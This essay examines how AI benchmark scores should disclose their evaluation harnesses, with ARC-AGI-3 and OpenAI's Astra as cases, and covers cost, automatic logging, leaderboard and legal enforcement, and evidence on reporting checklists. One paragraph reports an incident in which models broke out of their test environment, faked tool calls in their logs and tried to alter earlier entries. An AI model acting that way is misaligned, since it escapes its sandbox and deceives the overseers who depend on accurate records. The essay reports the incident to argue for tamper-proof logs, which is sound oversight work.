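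A hash works well for detecting changes, but it doesn't show whether the harness gave the model a map. The developer has to describe in words what the harness does. A description such as "The harness summarises the history every 100 turns" is useful to readers and reveals very little to competitors. In Astra's case, OpenAI could have named both settings in its footnote without giving away any secrets, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call.

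Cost is a weaker objection, because evaluators already have most of the information. Only the second run costs much, though a simpler harness doesn't always make it cheaper. Astra's Standard run at high effort cost $40,705, more than twice as much as the run that produced the headline result. But the second run doesn't need to cover every task. Running a random 14 of the 55 games, about a quarter, would have cost about $10,400. If the harness's effect varied between games with a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 14 games would have a standard error of about 11 points, small enough to clearly detect a gap of 45 points but not one of ten. There is little excuse for leaving out the second run on cheaper tests. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 200 attempts by GPT-5.4 in the bare loop cost $34.

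Developers also object that harnesses change every week, so any description is soon out of date. Reports should therefore describe the run, which can no longer change, instead of the product. For example, in its launch post, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context in Codex, and said it would become the default within weeks. The default memory setup for "Astra in Codex" was therefore about to change, so a score with that label needs a version number or at least a date.

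Reports should also explain corrections. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that he would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a published score. OpenAI could have done this with one line for each score it edited after the launch.

The most serious objection is that people will fill in the form carelessly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi needed written rules to decide what counted as an answer. "Greedy decoding", for instance, doesn't count as a full description of a model's settings, because it omits the output limit and the software that ran the model. Only two of the twelve papers they scored got full marks for that field. If Zhang and colleagues left network access off the example for their own card, developers with less interest in the subject will leave out much more.

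### Letting software fill in the form

Software can record many of these details automatically. ARC Prize's benchmarking tool logs each run and saves a scorecard on its server. The public copy is incomplete because the tool shortens long outputs and reasoning before sending them, to keep each message under 16 kilobytes. Whoever ran the test keeps the full replies. Gertler and colleagues also want software to generate harness descriptions from the configuration where possible, because separately maintained documents soon become outdated.

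Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, argue that researchers should publish the record of each attempt along with the rule that turned those records into a score. Other researchers could then apply a different rule to the same attempts. For example, if one team counts timeouts as failures and another drops them, a reader with the records can compute both scores and check whether the gap between two models remains. They also test whether existing public records are complete enough for this, and whether changing the rule alone can change a paper's conclusion.

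A log of the winning run omits the harnesses a developer tried and discarded, unless the developer logged those too. It can show that a prompt contained a hint, but not whether the person who wrote it had studied the test questions. Publishing full logs of ARC Prize's semi-private games would reveal the games, so only inspectors would have access to those logs, as with the harnesses used in dangerous-capability tests.

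An agent may also be able to tamper with the record. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. The agents had shared ways of faking tool calls, so some recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such fakes, all on a small scale. The investigators also found attempts to alter earlier entries but could not establish that any had succeeded. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the log stored where the agent cannot write to it, and compared regularly with an independent reading of the harness's actual configuration.

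Automatic logs are the best way to record versions, dates, retries, tokens and configuration changes. A person still has to report the purpose of the harness, the help people gave and the number of alternatives tried, but a form with only these items is short enough for someone to check.

### Who can require a report

Gertler and colleagues think the most likely enforcers are leaderboards that require disclosure for entry and institutional buyers that require it for purchase. Leaderboards are better placed because they control something companies want and can act before a score becomes public. ARC Prize already does much of this. Its policy requires separate labels for the two harnesses and a declaration whenever a model has tools. ARC Prize verifies outside submissions only if they are open source, and it can remove a result or bar a team that breaks the rules.

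These rules are stricter for independent teams than for large companies. An independent team has to publish its whole solution, while OpenAI's adapter may carry reasoning that nobody outside the company can read. ARC Prize also hasn't applied its labels consistently. In November, its results page listed adapter scores without them.

A benchmark operator has less control over how a score is presented outside its own website, as the spread of the mismatched comparison between Astra and Sol showed. ARC Prize lets companies show its "Verified" badge only beside verified scores, and it could also require them to name the harness wherever they show the badge. A company that cares more about the score than the badge might still leave the harness out, and a company that dislikes one benchmark's rules can advertise its results on another.

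Conferences can require a checklist with every paper. Zhang and colleagues want reviewers to ask which harness a team used as routinely as they ask about a model's settings. That would improve benchmark papers, but conferences can't set requirements for launch posts, where most of the best-known scores first appear.

Governments can compel disclosure, but the laws they have passed so far mainly address severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specifically require them to describe the harness, the budget or the number of attempts. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable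 statements made in good faith. That might cover a developer that reported a low score from a harness it knew to be weak. Developers must also explain how they consider industry-consensus best practices, so if harness reporting became such a practice, SB 53 would give it some legal weight without an amendment.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. That clause would have been the closest thing to a harness requirement in these state laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires published safety frameworks and prompt incident reports, but apparently omits the replication clause.

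The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could ask for harness code and logs that the public will never see, but how useful this is will depend on whether they consider the quality of the tests part of their job.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for high-risk systems. Developers will have to document how the system's components fit together, how they tested it and which changes they planned in advance, and the system will have to log events automatically. But an amendment this year postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, and many agents will fall outside the high-risk category. Gertler and colleagues examined several laws, including those of Colorado and South Korea, and conclude that none prescribes a common harness record. None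 of these laws would have required OpenAI to label its ARC-AGI-3 score more clearly.

### Whether reporting standards change practice

Medicine has the longest experience with such forms. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, dates from 1996, and many journals have endorsed it. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting looked better in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was that papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain adequately how the researchers had concealed upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between them, so part of the effect may be due to better journals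 being more likely to endorse it.

A randomised trial at the journal PLOS ONE had a more discouraging result. Hair and colleagues (2019) assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to normal handling or to a requirement that the researchers complete a similar checklist, ARRIVE. No paper in either group reported everything on the checklist. The requirement made little difference overall, which suggests that many researchers completed the checklist without changing their papers.

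At least one effort to improve reporting in machine learning appears to have worked. In 2019, the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging researchers to submit code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half the year before to about three-quarters. Because the two changes came together, and sharing code was already becoming more common, nobody can say how much the checklist contributed. Reviewers can also verify published code easily, unlike a statement that nobody intervened in a run.

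Checking researchers' answers to a reporting checklist seems to matter more than collecting them. In a small randomised trial at BMJ Open, Blanco and colleagues (2020) had an expert check 12 manuscripts against eight core CONSORT items and send the researchers specific requests for missing information. After revision, those papers adequately reported, on average, between one and two more items than 12 papers that went through ordinary peer review. A benchmark operator could likewise return incomplete submissions with a list of the missing details before posting the scores on the leaderboard.
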